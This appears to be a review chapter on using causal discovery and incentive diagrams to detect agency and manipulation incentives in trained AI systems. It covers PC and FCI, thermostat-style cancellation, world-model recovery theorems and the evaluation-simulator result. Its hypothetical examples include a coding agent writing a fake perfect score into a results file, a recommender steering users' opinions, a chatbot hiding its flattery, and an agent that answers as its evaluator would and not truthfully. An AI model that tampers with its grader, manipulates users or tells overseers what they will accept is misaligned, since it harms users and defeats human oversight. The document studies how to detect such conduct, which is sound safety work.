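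Leave-one-out discovery quickly becomes impractical. Suppose there are $N$ variables, counting mechanisms, and each has two possible values. There are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs to test and $2^{N-2}$ ways to fix the other variables, so the full search needs

$$N(N-1)\,2^{N-2}$$

comparisons.

| Ordinary variables | With their mechanisms | Ordered pairs | Comparisons per pair | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
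| 3 | 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | 262,144 | About 100 million |

The tests for terminal edges are in addition to this. Mechanisms also tend to have more than two settings. For instance, the mouse's position could match its choice, be the opposite of its choice, always be left, or always be right. The fifth assumption requires that the experimenter can arrange all four.

The search can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference, so it may find existing arrows quickly. But to show that an arrow is absent, it has to try every combination. This is unfortunate for safety analysis, because a finding of "no incentive" depends on absent arrows.

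The experimenter needs fewer training runs, because one trained policy can be reused for many changes to ordinary variables. With ten binary mechanisms, one of which is the policy, the experimenter would need to train a separate policy for each of the 512 combinations of the other nine, and to repeat runs if results vary.

Zachary Kenton guessed on the Alignment Forum that the work the method requires would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at roughly that rate, but the estimate leaves out the combinations. Kenton suggested merging variables if the method took too much work, and expected that merging would not usually affect whether the method found any agents, though it could change how many it found and which variables it labelled as decisions or utilities. Everitt thought the main value of the research was conceptual and that the existence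 of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant".

### Cheaper experiments

An analyst who already has a diagram can test it. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding which mechanism changes could alter an agent's policy if the diagram were correct. For each variable, the analyst adds an imaginary extra cause and uses d-separation to check whether any path from that cause to the agent's utility is open, given the decision and what the agent observes. If one is, changing that variable's mechanism can change the best policy.

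Suppose two analysts disagree about whether users' opinions affect a recommender's clicks. If opinions do affect clicks, changing how they respond to posts could lead to a different policy after retraining; otherwise, the policy should stay the same. The analysts could test this by training recommenders on several simulated populations whose opinions respond differently to posts, then comparing the resulting policies.

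The changes have to be large enough to alter which choice is best. In the earlier example, raising the provocative post's chance of changing opinions from 0 to 0.05 would leave the neutral post as the best choice, so the experiment would detect no effect. The analysts also need to hold the other mechanisms fixed, because otherwise the effect could come through a retrained click predictor.

Testing only the missing edges that could overturn a conclusion also saves effort. For the recommender scored on predicted clicks, that means testing the edge from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. If the five variables in its diagram are binary and the mechanisms stay as they are, the test takes at most eight comparisons and no retraining.

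When the whole graph is uncertain, Kenton and colleagues point to more efficient discovery algorithms. The ordinary variables cannot form cycles, so standard methods for acyclic graphs apply to them. The mechanisms need methods that allow cycles. Faster algorithms usually depend on stronger assumptions.

*DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) summarises how many experiments are enough to find an acyclic graph of $N$ measured variables. If no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, $N-1$ experiments that each set one variable are enough. If each experiment can set several variables at once, about $\log_2 N + 1$ are enough. For ten variables, these numbers are nine and five. Each experiment may still need many observations, and these limits do not cover mechanisms that form cycles.

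The DODO algorithm first observes a system at rest. It then sets each variable in turn to an unusually high value, uses statistical tests to see which others respond, and removes links that look indirect. In the hardest setting tested, its F1 score was 0.25 higher than that of the best observation-only method, but it lost this advantage with very few observations. The tests used artificial linear systems without agents. Because DODO changes one variable at a time from a single starting point, it could miss the effect of the cheese if the mouse started on a floor where it slipped half the time.

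### Measuring goal-directedness without retraining

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method in *Discovering Agents* for being theoretical and giving only a yes-or-no answer. Their alternative measures how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function. No later work appears to have applied the *Discovering Agents* method in full to a trained AI system.

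For each level of success that a system could achieve, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents that pursue the utility with different degrees of skill. For a single decision with $k$ options, the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ towards the utility $\mathcal{U}$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid pa^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

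where $\pi'$ ranges over those policies. The score shows how much better the best of them predicts the system's choices than random guessing would.

If a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time, its score is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, not whether the mouse wants it.

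MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

This approach can assess a frozen policy, but the experimenter still needs to run other policies in the same environment. The score also reflects only behaviour in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help distinguish a system's true goal from one that merely fits its behaviour in those situations.

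The measure also doesn't always separate means from ends. If a set of variables blocks every path between the decision and its target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The original mouse can get the cheese only by being in the right place, so it would score at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Likewise, a recommender whose posts affected clicks only through opinions would score at least as high for opinions as for clicks. The measure could therefore help to detect that the recommender was steering opinions, but to find out whether it was doing so only to get clicks, researchers would have to cut the link between opinions and clicks and retrain the recommender.

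## Inferring the graph from logged data

Retraining a recommender to settle each disputed arrow is expensive, but its owner already has records of what it showed people and what they did next. Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer a graph from such records without intervening on the system. Most of them test which variables are correlated and which of those correlations disappear once other variables are known.

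### What correlations leave open

Suppose a company records three things about each session: whether the posts were political, the user's opinion in a survey, and the number of clicks. Posts and clicks are correlated, but among users with the same opinion they are independent. Three graphs would produce this pattern:

- posts → opinion → clicks
- posts ← opinion ← clicks
- posts ← opinion → clicks

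Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them, however much data the company collects. The graphs posts → opinion → clicks, posts ← opinion → clicks and posts ← opinion ← clicks are Markov equivalent, but only the first has the path that would give the recommender an incentive to change opinions. The collider posts → opinion ← clicks is not equivalent to them, because it would make posts and clicks independent unless we condition on opinion.

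Time order can determine which way the arrows point. If users saw the posts before the survey and clicked after it, only the first graph remains. Time order helps even more when posts also affect clicks directly, as in the standard recommender. Every pair of variables is then linked, no independence appears, and all six ways of directing the links without a cycle fit the data, but time order rules out five of them. It can't show that an arrow exists, though, since an earlier event may only share a cause with a later one.

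Inferring a graph from independences takes two assumptions. Under the Markov condition, the data contain every independence that the graph implies. Under faithfulness, they contain no others, so variables never look independent just because two effects cancel. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the two assumptions as "no correlation without causation" and "no causation without correlation".

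### The PC algorithm and its relatives

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the model for many later methods. It has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between any pair that tests as independent. Repeat the tests on the remaining pairs while controlling for one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. Record which variables made each deleted pair independent.
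3. Find every trio $X - Y - Z$ in which $X$ and $Z$ have no link. If $Y$ was not among the variables that made $X$ and $Z$ independent, direct both arrows into $Y$.
4. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

In the example, posts and clicks are independent after controlling for opinion, so PC deletes the link between them. That independence also means opinion isn't a collider, so PC leaves the other two links without directions.

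One wrong test can change this result. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which each variable only weakly affects the next. If we relabel it posts → opinion → clicks, the correlation between posts and clicks is about 0.04. With 1,000 records, a standard test at the 5% level would miss that correlation about three times in four. PC would then delete the link between posts and clicks before controlling for opinion, and step 3 would produce posts → opinion ← clicks, which lacks the path that represents manipulation. PC's test results would not reveal the mistake, but the dates would, because the clicks came after the survey.

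Score-based methods instead search through whole graphs, scoring each one by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. Greedy equivalence search, for example, adds links as long as the score improves, then removes links in the same way. The usual scores are equal for Markov equivalent graphs, so these methods cannot determine the same link directions. Other methods can find more directions by making stronger assumptions, such as that all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

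### Hidden causes and selected records

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when one is missing. Doctors give one treatment to the oldest 20% of patients and another to everyone else, and older patients are less likely to recover. With one choice of numbers, nobody on the first treatment recovers, compared with 37.5% on the second. But if everyone received the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received the second. Anyone whose records lacked the patients' ages would choose the worse treatment.

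Fast Causal Inference (FCI) extends PC to allow for hidden causes. It can draw a two-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden cause, and it marks any arrow end it can't determine. Its output, a partial ancestral graph, represents a class of possible graphs. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn that people easily read too much into such output. They would also keep language models from supplying edges.

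A two-headed arrow between posts and opinions represents a hidden common cause, so it would not complete a path from the recommender's decision to opinions. If an algorithm mistook a real effect of posts for a hidden common cause, the diagram would wrongly show that the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions. Engineers can reduce this risk by logging everything the recommender observes. Apart from random variation, its choice of posts depends only on those inputs, so any common cause of posts and opinions must affect posts through them, and the analyst can control for them.

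Selection can create links too. Suppose half of all users like the posts and half are agitated, independently of each other, and users who neither like the posts nor are agitated leave the site. Among those who remain, half of the people who like the posts are agitated, while everyone who dislikes them is. The logs would show a strong correlation between two things that don't affect each other.

Hou, Park and Li (2026) prove in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* that intervening on each observed variable in turn is enough to remove the ambiguity, and in the worst case is necessary. Even then, the result summarizes how the observed variables are related and does not identify the hidden ones.

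### How a competent agent hides its own influence

Faithfulness can fail when an agent cancels effects on purpose, even though effects would rarely cancel exactly by chance. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) traces the standard example to Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank to a thermostat. A good thermostat turns up the heating whenever it gets colder outside, so the room stays at the same temperature however much the heating runs.

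The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives a version without a feedback loop, in which someone sets the heating after checking the temperature outside. Let $X$ be the outside temperature, $y_0$ the desired room temperature, $e$ the error in setting the heating, and $v$ other disturbances such as draughts. Rewritten for heating $H$ and room temperature $Y$, the equations are

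$$H = y_0 - X + e, \qquad Y = X + H + v = y_0 + e + v.$$

The outside temperature has dropped out of $Y$ completely. The heating is still correlated with the room temperature, but only through its own errors. If the outside temperature typically varies by 5 degrees and the other disturbances by 0.5, the correlations are:

| Typical heating error | Heating and room temperature | The same, controlling for outside temperature |
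|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 degrees | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| None | 0 | Undefined, because the heating no longer varies |

With errors of 0.1 degrees, an analyst would need about half a million independent readings to have a good chance of detecting the correlation in the first column, but only about 200 for the one in the second. According to the blog post, ordinary regression on both variables therefore gets the effects right as long as control is imperfect. PC deletes the link before adjusting for any other variable, because its first test finds no correlation between heating and room temperature.

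The deleted arrow led out of the decision, so if the thermostat is scored on room temperature, the diagram has no path from the heating to the score. The thermostat is built only to control room temperature, but an analyst using this diagram would conclude that it has no incentive to do so.

The same could happen with people. Suppose a chatbot flatters users more when they are annoyed, just enough to keep their approval steady. Its logs would show no correlation between flattery and approval, and PC would delete the arrow that represents manipulation.

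An agent can hide its influence without holding anything steady. Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, includes causes that work best at one value and worse on either side, and notes that these are nearly uncorrelated with their effects. An agent that maximises a score tends to stay near the best value, so errors in either direction lower its score and the correlation between its choice and the score can fall to zero.

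Faltenbacher and colleagues propose checking whether the graph PC produces matches its test results. This catches some cancellations. In one of their examples, one variable affects another both directly and through a chain, and the two effects cancel. PC deletes the direct arrow but keeps the chain, so the graph implies a correlation that the tests did not find. The check would not catch the thermostat error, because PC also finds no correlation between the outside and room temperatures. PC therefore leaves the room temperature unlinked, which matches every test result.

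Adding a feedback loop does not help. Kennaway simulated a controller that senses only the variable it controls, not the disturbances. Its output had a correlation of 0.002 with that variable, which it directly affected, and of −0.999 with the disturbances, to which it had no direct link. Longer runs and different settings gave the same pattern.

*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) proves a related result for controllers that keep adjusting until no error remains. Once such a system settles, the measured temperature equals the target, so it gives no information about the house or the weather. The paper also shows that ordinary regression on data from a feedback loop can get the direction of an effect wrong. A variable that changes the heating for an unrelated reason can reveal the true effect. In a recommender, randomly chosen posts could serve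 as such a variable.

### Policies that adapt and retrain

Some discovery methods find causal directions by comparing data from different periods or places. They assume that mechanisms change independently, so when one changes, the others usually stay the same. For example, suppose users start reacting more strongly to political posts while the recommender's policy stays fixed. The mix of posts does not change, but the way opinions depend on posts does. If the analyst models posts as depending on opinions, both the distribution of opinions and the way posts depend on them have to change. The analyst therefore infers posts → opinion, the direction that requires fewer changes.

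If the company retrains the recommender on the new reactions, the mix of posts changes too. Both parts now change whichever way the analyst draws the arrow, so the analyst can no longer use the comparison to choose a direction. Kenton and colleagues define agents by this kind of adaptation, so the assumption is likely to fail whenever the logs cover a period when the agent was learning.

Retraining also creates a loop, because today's clicks affect tomorrow's posts. An analyst can avoid a cycle in the graph by giving each day its own variables, as Ziletti does with feedback in factories, but only if the records separate one day from the next. If the recommender updates daily but the company keeps only weekly totals, posts and clicks appear to cause each other within the same week.

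The loop can also make a recommender look more influential than it is. People who already like politics click on political posts and then see more of them, so posts and later opinions would be correlated even if posts changed nobody's mind. Controlling for the recommender's inputs removes this correlation. But if the recommender always shows the same posts to users with the same inputs, controlling for those inputs also removes all the variation needed to detect a real effect.

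### Tests on companies, factories and health records

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that tests discovery methods on real decisions. Its data cover 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, with 71 kinds of corporate action, such as completing an acquisition, and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue. The question for each of the 781 pairs was whether the action directly affected the item. In an incentive diagram, each direct effect would be an arrow leading out of a decision.

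Nobody knows the true answers, so three annotators who had not seen the data judged whether an accounting mechanism connected each pair. They could answer yes, no or uncertain, and they disagreed on 281 pairs. A financial expert resolved about 250 of these and set out principles for the rest. The annotators had been unanimous on only 95 of the 222 pairs finally labelled direct causes (43%), compared with 347 of the 429 labelled non-causes (81%). So when a method misses a pair labelled a direct cause, the label may sometimes be wrong.

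Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a direct effect of an action above a non-effect of the same action. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Six discovery methods | 0.528 to 0.700 |
| Simple correlation between actions and later changes in the items | 0.824 |
| How often other actions affect the same item, according to the labels | 0.860 |

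The last method used no company data, so a method can score high by identifying which items are easy to affect. With that advantage removed, simple correlation scored 0.643 and the best discovery method scored 0.579. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers used the labels to choose each method's settings.

Label errors probably don't explain the poor results, because a simple before-and-after comparison of companies scored no better on the pairs where the annotators were unanimous (0.647) than on all the pairs (0.658). The rarity of many actions was a bigger problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers needed about 752 examples of an action. Forty of the 71 actions had fewer, and those actions accounted for 132 of the 222 direct causes. If a recommender manipulated users only occasionally, its logs could likewise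 contain too few examples to detect the effect.

Another method, which allowed for hidden common causes, drew no causal arrow for any of the direct pairs in 32 runs. Almost every link it kept was a two-headed arrow. Jonnalagedda and colleagues attribute this to computational limits, since the method could control for only two variables at a time. An analyst who took the output literally would conclude that none of these decisions affected the company's finances.

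Ziletti's benchmark, also from November 2026, uses simulated factories, so the true causes are known. It tests how well eight methods find the direct causes of an outcome, such as product quality, in 119 settings with ten factories each. Time order made a large difference. Simple correlation ranked an effect of the outcome as its most likely cause in 33% of factories, while Granger causality, which tests whether one variable's past helps to predict another, did so in 1%. In the settings that combined several difficulties, Granger causality did best, but it ranked a true cause first only 48% of the time and found no causes in 31% of factories.

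Adding a controller barely affected three of the better methods, but this is weak evidence that they can handle a competent agent. The benchmark did not require them to find the links from the controller's valve or from the disturbance the controller was cancelling.

It is also hard to tell from the data which method's graph to believe. In *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024), Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues applied 14 algorithms to 253,680 health survey responses. Two ran out of time and one produced contradictory arrows. The other 11 produced very different graphs that predicted diabetes about equally well. Likewise, accurate click predictions would be little reason to trust a recommender's diagram.

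### Decisions when several graphs remain

An analyst may not need to find the true graph. Park and Lee consider an agent that can set some variables to raise a reward but knows only a partial ancestral graph. Their algorithm finds every set of variables that could be the best one to intervene on in at least one graph consistent with that partial graph. The agent can then experiment with only those sets, because the best one is among them whichever graph is true.

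An analyst can rule out an incentive if no graph in the equivalence class has the necessary path. In the example of posts, opinion and clicks, one of the three equivalent graphs has that path, so the correlations alone can't rule out an incentive for the recommender. The analyst could have ruled it out if the data had implied the collider posts → opinion ← clicks, because no equivalent graph would have had the path.

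Both conclusions depend on the true graph being in the class. After PC deletes the arrow from heating to room temperature, the heating has no effect on room temperature in any graph in its class, so someone who used that class to decide what to try would never try adjusting the heating.

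## What a trained agent reveals about its own causal model

When a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, a causal discovery algorithm can miss its influence. The thermostat's behaviour still contains information, because how far it turns up the heating in cold weather depends on how strongly the weather and the heating affect the room. Several recent theorems show that an agent's choices reveal much of the causal graph behind them if the agent performs well under enough different conditions.

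### The agent's graph and the world's graph

An agent acts on its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one causal model for the real environment and another, the agent's subjective model, for what the agent believes about it. In one example, a football referee relies on linesmen to report whether a player is offside. The linesmen are always right, but the referee thinks they have taken bribes. The referee's graph therefore lacks the real graph's arrow from the player's position to the report, so the referee ignores accurate reports and honestly makes wrong calls.

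Tampering can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a coding agent can do its task, which earns an expected score of 0.8, or skip the task and write a perfect score of 1 into a results file. The agent receives the 1 only if the grader reads that file, and otherwise scores 0.

| Does the edit change the score? | Does the agent believe that it does? | What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
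| Yes | Yes | Edits the file | 1 |
| Yes | No | Does the task | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | Edits the file | 0 |
| No | No | Does the task | 0.8 |

If the grader ignores the file, a correct diagram of the system has no path from the edit to the score, so the path test finds no incentive to tamper with the file. An agent that believes the grader reads the file will edit it anyway. The test still holds, because it covers only optimal policies and this agent's policy is not optimal. If the grader does read the file but the agent doesn't know this, the test finds an incentive that the agent won't act on, at least until it learns how the grader works.

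A causal graph of the world shows what an ideal agent would gain from tampering, but a graph of the trained agent's own causal model is a better guide to what that agent will try.

### Recovering a graph from choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent is adaptable enough, its causal graph must closely match the world's, at least for the variables that affect its utility. The agent knows when something in its environment has changed, and chooses a policy for the new conditions without retraining. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

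The experimenter can fix a variable at some value, shift it, or swap its values around, and can also apply several such changes at random with chosen probabilities. If the agent responds optimally to all of them, its policies determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of its utility, even variables that the agent never observes. This holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned parameters, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

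The proof works by mixing two environments and finding where the agent's preferred choice switches. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, work through a small example, whose numbers also fit a story about a lawn. An agent guesses whether the grass is dry or wet without seeing it, and scores 1 if it is right. The grass is dry with probability 0.7 if there is no rain and 0.1 if there is. The experimenter doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the agent's guesses:

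1. The experimenter prevents rain and tells the agent. It guesses that the grass is dry.
2. The experimenter soaks the grass instead and tells the agent. It guesses that the grass is wet.
3. The experimenter prevents rain with probability $q$ and soaks the grass otherwise. The agent knows $q$ but not which of the two happened. The experimenter varies $q$ to find where the guess switches.

Let $p$ be the probability that the grass is dry without rain. In the mixed environment the grass is dry with probability $qp$, so guessing "dry" scores $qp$ on average and guessing "wet" scores $1 - qp$. The two are equal when $qp = 1/2$. The agent switches at $q = 5/7$, which gives

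$$p = \frac{1}{2 \times 5/7} = 0.7.$$

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with rain. The agent now starts by guessing "wet", so the other environment must be one where the grass is certain to be dry. The switch comes at $q = 5/9$, which means the grass is wet with probability 0.9 and dry with probability 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, rain affects the grass.

With more variables, the experimenter starts with those that affect the utility directly and works backwards through their causes, holding the other variables fixed. Kenton and colleagues' leave-one-out discovery makes the same kind of comparison, but their experimenter measures every variable, while here the experimenter must be able to change every variable but measures only the agent's decision.

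### What an imperfect agent leaves out

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose regret, the expected utility they lose compared with the best policy, stays below some limit. If the lawn agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between $q = 0.64$ and $q = 0.79$. The experimenter's estimate of $p$ could then be anything from 0.64 to 0.78. If rain lowered the chance of dry grass only from 0.70 to 0.65, the experimenter might be unable to tell whether rain had any effect.

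The method draws an arrow only if the effect is too large for the agent's mistakes to explain. The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows, but it may omit real arrows whose effects are weak. Missing arrows are more dangerous than false ones for the control test.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other, and a choice between two options. Their simulated agent chose the better option unless the worse one was within the regret limit, in which case it picked at random. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options, the method still found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

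Every environment had an arrow between the two variables, so the experiment tested whether the method could find the arrow's direction, but not whether it could detect that an arrow was missing. The experiment also used calculated agents rather than trained networks.

The method also requires the experimenter to know the agent's utility function, because an experimenter who was wrong about what the agent valued would infer the wrong probabilities even from accurate observations. If a correct guess of "wet" were worth twice as much to the lawn agent as a correct guess of "dry", for example, a switch at $q = 5/7$ would mean that $p$ was 0.93, not 0.7.

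The experimenter also cannot draw the same conclusion after retraining the agent for each change, because the new policies might reveal how the environment works even if the original agent didn't know it.

### When the agent's actions change its environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through any other variable. Tampering and manipulation work through another variable, such as a reward function or a user's opinions. Their theorems therefore cover a system that predicts clicks, but not a recommender that changes people's opinions to get more clicks. They expected to be able to remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

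*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that adaptable agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect their environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model. Friedl and colleagues call the result a "partial generalisation" of the original theorem.

The earlier workshop paper, which contains the example behind the lawn story, shows how much the experimenter may have to supply. Its algorithm needs a truly optimal agent and takes these things as given:

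- which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities
- which variables the utility depends on, and how

In the standard recommender, the path that matters is posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The experimenter would have to know the link from posts to opinions because it is a direct effect of the decision, and the link from opinions to clicks because clicks are the utility, so they would learn nothing new from the algorithm about whether the path exists. If the path were longer, with opinions affecting clicks only by changing what users browsed, the algorithm could recover the arrow from opinions to browsing.

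The algorithm can do more when an agent acts repeatedly. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the previous decision as an ordinary variable, and the experimenter needs to know only a decision's effects within the same time step. Suppose a recommender is told that someone intervened to make all of yesterday's posts political. If it chooses different posts today, with everything else held fixed, it must have learned that yesterday's posts affect something that matters today. This could reveal the arrow from posts to later opinions that an analyst of manipulation is looking for. But it would show only that the recommender had learned the effect, not that it would choose posts in order to produce it.

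This version assumes that the environment works the same way at every step. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an irrigation system in a place with a dry season and a rainy one. Someone who observed only two consecutive days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation has no effect on the soil, because the soil is already saturated. The same mistake could occur with a recommender that could change opinions only around an election. The number of calculations also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

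### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent acts over many steps and can see the full state of its environment, so its actions may help it succeed through any part of that state. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The theorem requires the agent to achieve each goal at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

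To recover the agent's model, the experimenter gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observes which it chooses. For example, the agent might have to commit at the start either to an action working more than $k$ times in 50 attempts or to it working $k$ times or fewer. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how often the action works.

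If an action leads from one state to another with probability $P$, the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Putting some numbers into the formula gives:

| True probability | Number of sub-goals | $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
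| 0.01 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best one must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But for the rare event in the last row, the error can be twice the probability itself. If a bug let an agent alter its reward in one attempt in a hundred, the recovered model might give this a probability of zero.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues construct a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could infer them from its policy.

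A simplified version of the procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Unlike Richens and Everitt's method, this one can't determine the direction of an arrow between two variables in the same time step. If a post changes a user's mood and opinions in the same step, the recovered model will predict both changes, but it won't show which of the two affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one.

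The theorem applies to agents that score well in the real environment, so it doesn't cover the agent that edits a file the grader never reads. Richens and colleagues therefore consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, which for the file-editing agent would include the false arrow from the edit to the score. But the experimenter has to assume that the agent has such a model and acts on it consistently.

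### Two goals that produce the same behaviour

All these methods assume that the experimenter knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on behaviour alone can leave the agent's goal undetermined. They consider how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be true.

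Suppose a company trains an agent to say whether code is correct, and rewards it when its answer matches an engineer's verdict. The engineer judges all the training examples correctly but would miss some subtle bugs. Training could produce an honest agent or an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it expects the engineer to consider true.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer | In the training data? |
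|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Yes |
| Subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | No |

The table assumes that the honest agent can spot the subtle bug. The two agents give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same rewards.

The proof generalises this example. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, rewards cannot favour an agent with one goal over an equally capable agent with the other. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the engineer would accept" are two such goals if the engineer never makes a mistake in training. If the engineer would make a mistake in some other situation, the two goals require different answers there. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may therefore produce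 an agent with either goal.

Correcting the engineer's verdicts is still worthwhile, because Friedl and colleagues also show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator. This second theorem relies on Richens and Everitt's result and has the same restrictions, including the one on decisions that affect utility through other variables.

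The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Real learning algorithms probably favour some policies over others even when those policies earn equal reward. This bias might favour honest policies, but developers would need evidence of that from a source other than the agent's training scores. The theorem also does not rule out training methods that use information about the agent's internal workings.

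The two goals correspond to different utility nodes in an incentive diagram. Suppose the agent can also add comments that make code look more convincing without changing whether it works. If its utility depends on the engineer's verdict, the diagram has a path from the comments through the engineer's beliefs to the utility, so the agent may have an incentive to manipulate the engineer. If its utility depends on whether its answer is true, there is no such path. Both diagrams fit the training data as long as the comments never fool the engineer.

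More data of the same kind would not distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator, which answers as the engineer would. Researchers could instead plant subtle bugs that they know about but the engineer would miss, then check whether the agent reports them. An evaluation simulator would not. But an agent that passed might still copy the engineer's mistakes in other situations, and researchers cannot plant bugs that no human would recognise.

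### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some feature of the world from these numbers. Then they change the activations and check whether the network behaves as if that feature had changed.

Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and had learned an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data.

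Such experiments can find knowledge that an agent's choices don't reveal. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may understand its environment but plan badly, in which case their own method could underestimate what it knows. But they also warn that a trained probe may itself supply part of the world model, which can make it unclear how much the network contains. They see a risk of circular reasoning too, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its representation of the world comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, which the experiment is supposed to show.

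Even if an intervention clearly changes a network's behaviour, more than one causal graph can explain why. Suppose a recommender's network predicts how many clicks each post will get from its own appeal ($a$) and how many extra clicks it will bring by changing the user's opinions ($b$), then ranks posts by $a + b$. An analyst could describe the same network using the sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $t = a - b$.

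| | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | $t$ | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After setting $b$ to 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both descriptions correctly predict the effect of this intervention and of any other change to the two numbers. In the graph with $a$ and $b$, the expected gain from changing opinions has its own arrow to the ranking. In the graph with $s$ and $t$, only a general estimate of clicks affects the ranking, and no node represents opinions. An analyst who chose $s$ and $t$ could therefore overlook the part of the calculation that concerns manipulation.

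A probe's result can also leave unclear what a feature represents. In the code example, a probe trained to detect correct code and one trained to detect code the engineer would approve would have the same labels for every training example, so they could find the same feature. Changing that feature might reverse the agent's answer, but this would not show whether the feature represented correctness or the engineer's approval.

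Planted bugs would also help here. If a feature tracks whether the code works, even when a bug would fool the engineer, the feature probably represents correctness. This test could expose an agent that represents the bug internally but still answers as the engineer would.

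## Experiments on influence over users

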